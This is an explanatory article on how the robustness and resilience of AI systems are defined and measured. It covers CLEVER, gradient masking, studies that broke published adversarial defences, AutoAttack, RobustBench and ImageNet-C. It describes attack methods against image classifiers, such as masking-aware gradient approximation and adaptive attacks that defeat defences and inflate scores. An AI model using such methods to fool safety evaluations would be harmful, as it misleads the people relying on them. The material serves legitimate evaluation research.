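# Measuring the robustness and resilience of AI systems

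## What do robustness and resilience mean, and what would a score have to do?

Robustness and resilience describe how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves when conditions are worse than its designers hoped. Robustness is the ability to keep a stated level of performance under stated changes of input or conditions. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss from a disruption, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Both ideas are older than their use in AI, and control engineers, ecologists and economists all have versions of them.

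AI systems need robustness and resilience because of the way developers build them. In machine learning, developers fit a model to a large set of examples instead of writing down rules for the task, then check it on examples held back from the same set. A good result shows little more than that the model works on data resembling its training data. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, mention a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting in the clinics was poor.

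It would be convenient if every AI system had a single score for robustness and resilience, as refrigerators have energy ratings. Whether such a score could exist depends on what it would measure.

### Robustness and resilience

Suppose two cars drive into fog, each relying on a camera system that detects pedestrians. Car A is robust to fog because its system goes on detecting them nearly as well as before. Car B is not robust to fog, because its system starts to miss them, but it is resilient. A monitoring program registers the drop within a second or two, the car slows down and hands control to the driver, and the system takes over again when the fog lifts. Afterwards the engineers add foggy pictures to the training data.

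Car A is not obviously the better car, because if it has no monitor and no way to hand over control, it could keep driving when it can't see through fog thicker than its designers planned for. *Contested logistics* (2025), a paper on highways and railways under attack, argues more generally that a system hardened against familiar disruptions can become so specialised that an unfamiliar one causes a catastrophic failure. Resilience planning starts by assuming that the system will fail at some point.

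Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the distinction into two formulas. In reinforcement learning a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by collecting rewards. Here several programs learned to cooperate on tasks such as controlling the voltage in a power grid or flying a group of quadrotors. The robustness of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect while a disturbance $u$ stays switched on:

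$$\text{Robustness}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \big] \quad \text{from } s_0, \text{ with } u \text{ on}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over disturbances, starting states and runs, $s_0$ is the starting state, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. For resilience, the experimenters put the system into the state $s_u$ that the disturbance left behind, switch the disturbance off, and add up the reward from that moment $t_u$ onwards:

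$$\text{Resilience}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \gamma^{t_u} r_{t_u} + \gamma^{t_u+1} r_{t_u+1} + \dots \big] \quad \text{from } s_u, \text{ with } u \text{ off}$$

Some policies recovered well from bad starting states but failed under steady noise, while others did the reverse. Across 82,620 experiments, the two scores at first looked correlated, but the correlation was small under large disturbances, the cases one would most want to know about. The resilience formula covers recovery only after the disturbance has ended, so Car B's handover in the middle of the fog would not count. Both formulas also use total reward, so a policy that is better at its task scores higher on both, which probably explains some of the agreement under mild disturbances.

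*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) also uses separate metrics for robustness and resilience, in this case for an AI assistant that helps grid operators relieve overloaded power lines. The robustness metrics include how much the assistant's rewards and recommendations change when someone corrupts its inputs. The resilience metrics cover how far its performance falls and how long the loss lasts.

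Definitions of robustness and resilience vary, and some overlap. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts an international standard's definition of robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". It defines resilience as both withstanding adverse events and returning to normal function after them, and withstanding is hard to distinguish from robustness. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) treats robustness as one of four components of resilience, alongside adaptability, survivability and recoverability, and defines it as tolerating uncertainty without changing behaviour. By that definition, a car that slows down in fog is adaptable rather than robust. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) separates resilience from fault tolerance, the older discipline of keeping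 computers running when a component fails in a known way. Resilience in AI also has to cover failures specific to machine learning, such as tampering with a model's training data. "Resilience scores" from different research groups may therefore measure different things.

### Changes and attackers

A perturbation is a defined change, accidental or deliberate, to an input or an operating condition, such as a smudge on the lens, a missing sensor reading or a misspelt word. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, give the example of a model trained on pictures of traffic signs from places where it rarely snows, then used on the same signs in heavy snow. Sometimes the meaning of the data also changes. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts COVID-19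 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times, and dry cough and loss of smell were less clear signs of it. A model can also cause the shift, as when loan applicants find out which small transactions raise a credit score and start making them.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, which is an input $x'$ that is close to a valid input $x$, by some measure of distance, but produces a different output. In one attack, adding noise too faint for a person to see to photographs of moles made a model classify the moles as malignant with high confidence. The alteration can also be visible. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) opens with the well-known case of a stop sign that a model classifies as a speed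 limit sign because of a small sticker.

What such a test shows depends on the attacker the testers had in mind. A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) sorts attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's inner workings, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. Whether testers tried one matters because a defence that stops only attackers who don't know about it offers little protection.

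Testers usually sum up the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attacked goals that a judge (a person or another model) counts as successes. To interpret the rate, readers need to know the attacker's access and number of tries, because 5% against a black-box attacker with ten tries is a very different result from 5% against a white-box attacker with ten thousand.

### "Robust" is an incomplete predicate

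Freiesleben and Grote argue that calling a machine learning model simply "robust", as we might a person or a coffee machine, leaves out what anyone would need to test the claim. The research literature supports them. Tocchetti and colleagues started from about 100,000 search results, analysed 560 papers closely and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined". One common definition they report is insensitivity of a model's performance to errors in its own parameters, which is unrelated to how the model handles fog or attackers.

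Freiesleben and Grote's remedy is to treat robustness as a relation with four slots. The target is the thing that has to stay stable, most often the model's performance in use. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is the amount of movement in the target that the user will accept. A target is then robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

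$$d_T\big(T,\; T|_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ is the modifier, $D_M$ is the domain and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance. $d_T$ measures how far apart two values of the target are, and $do(M=m)$ means setting the modifier to $m$.

The sentence "this classifier is robust", said of a model that detects an infection from chest X-rays, is too incomplete to be true or false. There are many ways to complete it, and the table gives two, with invented figures.

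| Slot | A change of scanner | An attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of infected patients whom the model finds | Share of infected patients whom the model finds |
| Modifier | The scanner that produces the image | The pixel values of the image |
| Domain | Three named scanner models | Any change of up to 1% of the brightness range per pixel, by a white-box attacker |
| Tolerance | Two percentage points | Five percentage points |

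The claim in the scanner column is that the share of infected patients the classifier finds drops by at most two percentage points when the images come from any of three named scanner models instead of the original scanner. A hospital with enough images can check that. Evaluators call a statement like this, with a named system and a criterion for passing, a robustness claim, and they can audit it. If the classifier meets the scanner claim, that is not evidence that it also meets the attack claim.

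The definition with four slots gives a yes or a no, and one bad case anywhere in the domain is enough for a no. Li and colleagues' formula instead takes an average. If a model loses one percentage point on each of nine scanners and twenty on a tenth, the average loss is 2.9 points. With a tolerance of three points, the model passes on the average but fails the definition, because its loss on the tenth scanner is far above the tolerance.

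Robustness in this sense is also relative to how well the model performs under the original conditions. A classifier that performs equally poorly with the original scanner and the others counts as robust, so Freiesleben and Grote say the analysis only makes sense for a model that already works under ordinary conditions.

The domain over which robustness is defined also cannot include every circumstance. The no-free-lunch theorems, a set of results in learning theory, imply that there is always some distribution of data on which a model's performance drops. The ISO/IEC report on neural networks, on its usual reading, defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, so no model could meet its definition.

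Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reduce the scheme to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They wrote with the EU's AI Act in mind, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no metrics or thresholds. The first question is which aspect of performance has to hold up, and how far it may fall. In a filter that selects videos for children, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. In a system that detects shoplifters, the shop may accept false alarms if few thieves get past. The same drop in overall accuracy could be tolerable in one system and not in the other. The second question is which perturbations matter, which Tamponi and colleagues answer by considering the use case, the data and the type of model.

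They compare two published classifiers to show why the definition of robustness matters. Both are neural networks of the same broad family that detect disease in medical images. The developers of a kidney cancer classifier tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. They reported attack success rates and the change in AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates sick from healthy. The developers of a tuberculosis classifier trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, with no attacker involved. Each team could fairly say that it had tested robustness, but nobody could use the results to tell which classifier is more robust.

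This version is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's, which also allows a single prediction or an explanation of a prediction as the target, but it is more useful for planning a test. It still does not fill in the slots, and Tamponi and colleagues concede there is no unambiguous way to define the relevant perturbations, because a system's environment can produce ones that nobody anticipated.

### What a score would have to do

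A single robustness score would have to measure the intended property, be possible to compute, allow a fair comparison between systems, and still hold outside the test.

The demand that a score measure what it is said to measure goes by the name of construct validity. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a very simple score for a model $m$ and a perturbation $\phi$, the accuracy on altered data divided by the accuracy on clean data:

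$$R_m^{\phi} = \frac{A_{\phi}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose a robustness score divides a classifier's accuracy in fog by its accuracy in clear weather. A classifier that is right 50% of the time in both conditions scores 1.0, while one that is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 90% in fog scores about 0.95. The ratio measures stability, but it ranks the first classifier higher even though the second is more accurate in both conditions. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues more broadly that evaluating accuracy has no theoretical justification as a way to measure robustness, and sets out what a proper metric would need before proposing one.

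Computation is easy in the scanner example, where the domain has three members, but not in the attack example. If each pixel in a greyscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels can become one step lighter, become one step darker or stay the same, the number of possible images has 375 digits. Nobody can try them all, so an evaluator has to either prove something about the whole set or test a sample and risk missing a bad case.

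A fair comparison needs the same target, domain and tolerance for both systems and, where there is an attacker, the same effort from the attacker. Someone must still decide how to combine the results. Suppose one model's ratio is 0.95 in fog and 0.70 in snow, and another's is 0.85 in both. A plain average puts the second model ahead, 0.85 to 0.825, but the first would suit a city that never has snow better. Choosing the weights requires judgement about what matters and where, and NIST likewise calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds. Adding resilience makes this harder, because combining both properties into one number would require deciding how a small loss that lasts an hour compares with a total failure that lasts ten seconds.

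Natural shifts are often unexpected, so researchers use artificial distortions as stand-ins. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention replacing part of a traffic-sign picture with white pixels to imitate snow. Even a very precise score on such pictures can't establish whether a good result on them predicts a good result in a real blizzard.

When people say that there is "no simple score" for robustness, they can therefore mean three things. They may mean that the score is undefined, because nobody has filled in the slots or because the demands on the concept conflict. Hornischer proves one such conflict. Four requirements on robustness and trustworthiness, each plausible alone, together imply that no behaviour a model shows on some inputs but not others can count as trustworthy. A probabilistic notion of robustness avoids this conclusion by giving up one of the four, so the proof rules out only the combination.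 People may also mean that the score is uncomputable, because the property is well defined but no feasible procedure finds its value. Or they may mean that the score is uninformative. An evaluator can define the white-pixel score exactly and compute it in minutes, but a buyer in a snowy town may still learn nothing from it about whether the car will stop.

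## What happened when researchers proposed a single robustness score?

Researchers have come closest to a single robustness score in image classification, where a program sorts pictures into classes such as cats and trucks. A classifier's answer either changes or stays the same, so what counts as a failure is hard to dispute. A computer can also measure exactly how far apart two pictures are.

### The smallest change that fools a classifier

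The obvious candidate for a score is the size of the smallest change to a picture that alters the classifier's answer. For a picture $x_0$ that the classifier puts in class $c(x_0)$, this minimal adversarial distance is

$$\Delta_{\min}(x_0) = \min\big\{\, \|\delta\|_p \;:\; c(x_0+\delta) \neq c(x_0) \,\big\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, and the norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size. Researchers mostly use the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Averaging the minimal distance over many test pictures gives one number for the classifier.

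Under the four-slot definition, robustness means that a claim holds over a chosen domain. Minimal distance measures how far the domain can grow before the claim fails, so researchers don't have to choose its size, though they still have to choose the norm and the test images.

Computing the minimal distance exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers ran attacks, which are programs that search for a picture close to the original that fools the classifier. If an attack finds one at a distance of 0.6, the minimal distance is at most 0.6, but it could be 0.1 if the search was poor. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued that such a number depends on the quality of the attack as well as the robustness of the network, and they proposed a score that doesn't require an attack.

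### The CLEVER score

They named it CLEVER, for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". A neural network gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Call the picture's class $c$ and some rival class $j$. The margin between them is $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, and the rival can't win while the margin is positive. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

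$$g(x_0+\delta) \;\ge\; g(x_0) - L\,\|\delta\|$$

and the right-hand side stays above zero as long as $\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $g(x_0)/L$. No change smaller than that ratio can turn $c$ into $j$. The constant $L$ is a local Lipschitz constant, which here means the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within a chosen radius $R$ of the picture.

So far this is a theorem, and anyone who knew $L$ would have a guaranteed floor under the minimal distance. The difficulty is finding $L$. A picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528 pixel values in the format that Weng and colleagues used, and nobody can check the slope at every point around it. CLEVER estimates $L$ from samples:

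1. Pick 1,024 random points within the radius $R$ of the picture. At each one, compute the gradient of the margin, which is the list of its slopes with respect to every pixel value, and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, allows only three families of distribution for such maxima in the limit, and this is the one suited to a quantity with a highest possible value.
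4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate of $L$ and divide the margin by it. If the result is larger than $R$, record $R$.
5. Repeat for every rival class and keep the smallest result.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a score of 9 for cat, 5 for dog and 3 for truck. The margin over dog is 4. The largest gradient norms for that margin are 7.2, 7.6, 7.5 and so on, and the distribution fitted to them ends at 8, so the result for dog is 4/8 = 0.5. The margin over truck is 6, but the estimated maximum gradient norm is 20, so the result for truck is 6/20 = 0.3. The CLEVER score is the smaller result, 0.3, even though dog had the second-highest classifier score.

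If the slope towards truck reaches 40 in a narrow region that none of the samples hit, the theorem guarantees a distance of only 6/40 = 0.15, and the score is twice the guaranteed distance it was meant to estimate. Weng and colleagues found that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted their maxima well for nearly all pictures, but a good fit to the sampled slopes is not much evidence about slopes that the samples missed.

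Weng and colleagues computed the score for 11 networks and compared it with the distances that two attacks found. The score was usually smaller, as a floor should be. The main exception was a network called Inception-v3, where the score was larger than the distance the stronger attack found for 15% to 25% of the pictures, depending on the rival class. For those pictures the score was too high to be a floor, because the attack had found a fooling picture at a shorter distance. The researchers point out that the error was fairly small.

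CLEVER and the attack also disagreed about which of the three ImageNet networks was the most robust. These are average $\ell_2$ distances for a rival class picked at random:

| Network | Distance found by the stronger attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The two columns rank the networks in opposite orders. The true distances are unknown, so these figures don't show which ranking, if either, is right.

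### Goodfellow's staircase

A few months later came a short reply from Google. "An estimate of a bound is not a bound," wrote Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, and he gave a counterexample. Take an ordinary network with no defences and put a staircase function in front of it, which rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels:

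$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255\,x \rceil}{255}$$

A staircase is flat except at the edges of its steps, so the gradient of the combined network is zero at practically every point, and random samples will almost never land on an edge. In the cat example, the estimated steepest slope would drop to zero and the score would rise from 0.3 to the cap $R$, which Weng and colleagues had set at 5. But the network would be no harder to fool, because digital photographs usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels already, and the staircase does not change them, including the ones that fool the network.

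Goodfellow anticipated the objection that the theorem behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps. He replaced the jumps with very short, steep ramps, which the theorem does cover. The samples nearly always miss the ramps too.

The staircase is an example of gradient masking, which is anything that makes a network's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples. It can happen by accident, because computers store numbers with limited precision and can round a very small slope inside a network to zero. Goodfellow's most practical complaint was that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

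The score's inventors replied the same year, in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), that they meant it for designers who know how their own network processes a picture. Such a designer can get around the staircase by sending the picture through it as usual but leaving it out when computing the gradient. This works because the staircase hardly changes the picture. They tested the method on 100 ImageNet pictures and a 121-layer network, with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. Masking no longer raised the average score, which for a random rival class was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 with the colours reduced to eight levels per channel, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

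That deals with the staircase only if the designer knows it is there, and Goodfellow had already granted that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. His complaint about silent failure still stands. The sentence about bounds also stands, because the score was too high for up to a quarter of Inception-v3's images even though that model had no staircase in front of it.

### Twenty-two defences

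The trick of leaving out the awkward step when computing the gradient came from research on attacks, where gradient masking had caused more serious problems. Most attacks on image classifiers start from a picture and repeatedly change its pixel values a little in the direction that, according to the gradient, increases the error fastest. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails and the tester reports that the classifier is robust, even though other search methods can still find adversarial examples.

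*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps like the staircase, some added randomness so the gradient changed between runs, and some passed the picture through such a long computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

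Athalye and colleagues bypassed each of these while keeping to the developers' chosen perturbation sizes. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly. One kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, which was consistent with its developers' claims. The other kept 15% under a perturbation limit about half as large.

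The study also lists symptoms of masking. A black-box attack should not do better than a white-box one, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should succeed every time, so a success rate below 100% is a sign that something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) later proposed measuring the degree of masking, so that testers could compare networks without first designing a special attack for each.

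After 2018, nearly all developers of defences began to test them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this better testing had produced better defences. They attacked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and defeated all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness, because the attacks reduced their accuracy to that of a baseline model.

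Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen cannot be used to estimate the failure rate across the literature. They did, however, choose the defences before knowing the results. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own.

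Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. If they are right, no fixed procedure will reliably find the weakness of a new defence, and any score from one is provisional.

### Why an attack can only set a ceiling

What testers usually report is robust accuracy. It is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right under every permitted change:

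$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{\, i : c(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\big\}$$

There are $n$ test pictures, $y_i$ is the correct class of picture $x_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change. A picture counts if the classifier labels it correctly and the picture's minimal adversarial distance is larger than $\varepsilon$.

An attack can't try every possible change to a picture, so the tester counts the pictures for which none of the attempted changes worked. That count includes every picture that is truly robust, plus any for which the attack missed a change that would have worked. The measured figure is therefore always at least as high as the true one. As long as the classifier and the test stay the same, a better attack can lower the figure, but nothing can raise it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to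 find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

This also makes comparisons awkward. If one classifier measures 60% and another 55%, the true values could be 20% and 50%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every team tests its own defence with its own attack, a high score may only mean that the attack was weak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the developers' choice of attack. They found two common reasons why the standard attack failed. One was the step size, or how far the attack moves the pixels each time, which the tester had to set by hand. The other was the way the attack measured its progress. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a thousand changes none of its decisions, but it can push the network's confidence so close to 100% that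 the gradient the attack follows rounds to zero.

The researchers proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are improved versions of the standard attack that adjust their own step size, and one of these also uses a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the picture. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed on, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail.

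Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10%. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on this test. It fixes the pictures, the norm, the size of the change and the attacks, and gives the attacker full white-box access. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves on submitted models. They exclude classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation procedure that runs on every picture, because no standard attack works reliably against them. These three kinds of classifier correspond closely to the three kinds of masking from 2018.

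In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on the four attack leaderboards. The table shows the highest AutoAttack result on each leaderboard and the same model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Pictures | Limit on the change | Models | Highest AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
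| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 75.28% | 93.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Every model in a row was given the same test, so the figures within it are comparable in a way they never were before 2020. Researchers could see, for instance, that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training and that several published defences were much weaker than claimed. Comparing figures from different rows means little, because the 87% in the second row comes from an easier test than the 75% above it.

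AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness even within a single row of the leaderboard. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which scrambles the gradients. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and it fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. They then added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the figure by more than 0.2% after the gradient-based attacks have finished. They also added a second column to the leaderboard for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any attack has produced.

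### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench now ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of pictures they still classify correctly after someone changes them by amounts that are hard to see. In April 2026, the top entry on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard was an adversarially trained network from 2024 with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021. The 2024 network classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so these changes cause it to misclassify about 20 more pictures in every hundred.

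The second-place entry is the same network with an extra operation called MeanSparse, which smooths out small variations in the network's internal signals. On AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appears to improve the network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to it, which used the gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, brought the figure down to 73.10%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse similarly appeared to raise a network from 42.67% to 44.78% until an adapted attack cut it to 42.25%. Both apparent gains came from a weakness in the test. These results don't show that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because all of the figures are upper bounds and the original networks may not have been attacked as thoroughly.

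Bunzel ranks models by the AutoAttack column and so describes the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but it is second on the leaderboard. Six years after AutoAttack appeared, which model ranks as best still depends on whether someone has attacked the top one by hand.

Attempts to automate more of that work have so far mostly improved the standard test. For example, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles a set of attacks from AutoAttack's components, whereas Croce and Hein had chosen theirs by hand. A better standard set gives a tighter upper bound on the robustness of many models at once, but the next defence may still need an attack that isn't in the set, as Tramèr and colleagues argued. New defences have also stopped appearing on the leaderboard, where the newest model Bunzel found dates from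 2024.

### What the number leaves out

Fixing the size of the change makes the test manageable, but the ranking can depend on the size chosen. Suppose every picture has a minimal distance of 9/255 for classifier A, while for classifier B half the pictures have a minimal distance of 4/255 and half 30/255. At the leaderboard's limit of 8/255, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At 10/255, A scores zero and B still scores 50%.

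The average over all pictures also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied a lot from class to class and was especially low for deer under the limit on changes to each pixel value. If the weak class were pedestrians, that weakness would matter more than a point or two on the average.

Adversarial training can also lower a model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The leaderboard shows that accuracy but not what a similar model would have achieved without adversarial training, so Bunzel looked up the missing figures. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or the closest standard design. The largest gap was 20.5 points, while at the other extreme the robust model was very slightly more accurate. The CIFAR comparisons are less reliable because Bunzel often had to substitute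 a related design whose accuracy was known. Bunzel refuses to combine the accuracy gap and the robust accuracy into one figure, arguing that any such formula hides information.

The leaderboard excludes defences with random components, even though Croce and colleagues acknowledge that such components can improve robustness.

All of this concerns small changes to pixel values. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for common corruptions such as noise and blur. These involve no attacker, and a model's score is its average accuracy over the types and strengths of corruption, so the scores aren't comparable with those on the other leaderboards. None of the leaderboards covers attacks such as a sticker on a stop sign. Croce and colleagues say that a good result does not guarantee that a model is safe to deploy, since these kinds of robustness may not represent the threats it will meet.

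## Does robustness to one kind of change predict robustness to another?

If a single underlying quality underlay how well an AI system handles fog, noise, new cameras and attacks, an evaluator could average the results of a few tests and use the score to help predict results on tests nobody ran. Most of the evidence on whether this is so comes from image classifiers, because researchers can download hundreds of them and run the same tests on all.

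### Fifteen ways to spoil a picture

The best-known average of this kind is the mean corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, along with a test set called ImageNet-C. The test set contains ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They discouraged researchers from training on these kinds of damage because they wanted to test how well a classifier handles unfamiliar damage.

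Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the raw error rates aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7%. Scores from different papers may not match exactly because research groups have prepared the damaged pictures in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

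ResNet-50's score of 76.7% may partly reflect better general accuracy, because it also made far fewer mistakes on undamaged pictures (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed the relative mean corruption error, which compares only the increase in errors when the pictures are damaged. ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that most of the improvement in corruption robustness came from better accuracy in general.

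The average also hides differences between corruptions. ResNet-18 does better overall than another network, VGG-19 (84.7% to 88.9%, where lower is better). VGG-19 does better in fog (75% to 78%) but far worse on pixelated pictures (102% to 80%).

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion test from sequences of nearly identical frames and counted how often a classifier changed its answer from one frame to the next. VGG networks handle corruptions worse than ResNets do, but some were at least as stable on these sequences. An adversarial-example defence that attackers had already bypassed still reduced the changes of answer by 41% on a smaller version of the test.

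### Robustness or just accuracy?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example of why raw accuracy on shifted data can mislead. One model is right on 80% of standard test pictures and 75% of shifted ones, while another is right on 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

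Subtracting one accuracy from the other isn't quite enough either, because the size of the drop that one should expect can depend on where the model started. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline. They plot ordinary models, trained without any special attention to robustness, by their accuracy on the standard and shifted pictures, and fit a line through them. Effective robustness is the height of a model above that line:

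$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

$\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on standard pictures, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted ones, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 70% under the shift, and those with 90% usually get 80%. The first model then has effective robustness of +5 points, and the second −4.

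A buyer who expects only shifted pictures should still pick the second model. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a technique improves accuracy under the shift by more than the model's standard accuracy predicts. It can also rise when a technique lowers accuracy on both sets of pictures, if standard accuracy falls more. To catch this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the accuracy under the shift with the technique minus the accuracy without it. A useful technique should score above zero on both measures.

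### Artificial damage and real photographs

Taori and colleagues then evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. In the synthetic conditions, the researchers altered existing pictures with noise, simulated weather or adversarial attacks. The natural conditions used only unaltered photographs. ImageNetV2, for instance, contains new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

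Every ordinary model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, although people do about equally well on both. A line fitted to the models' accuracy on the original test accounted for practically all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

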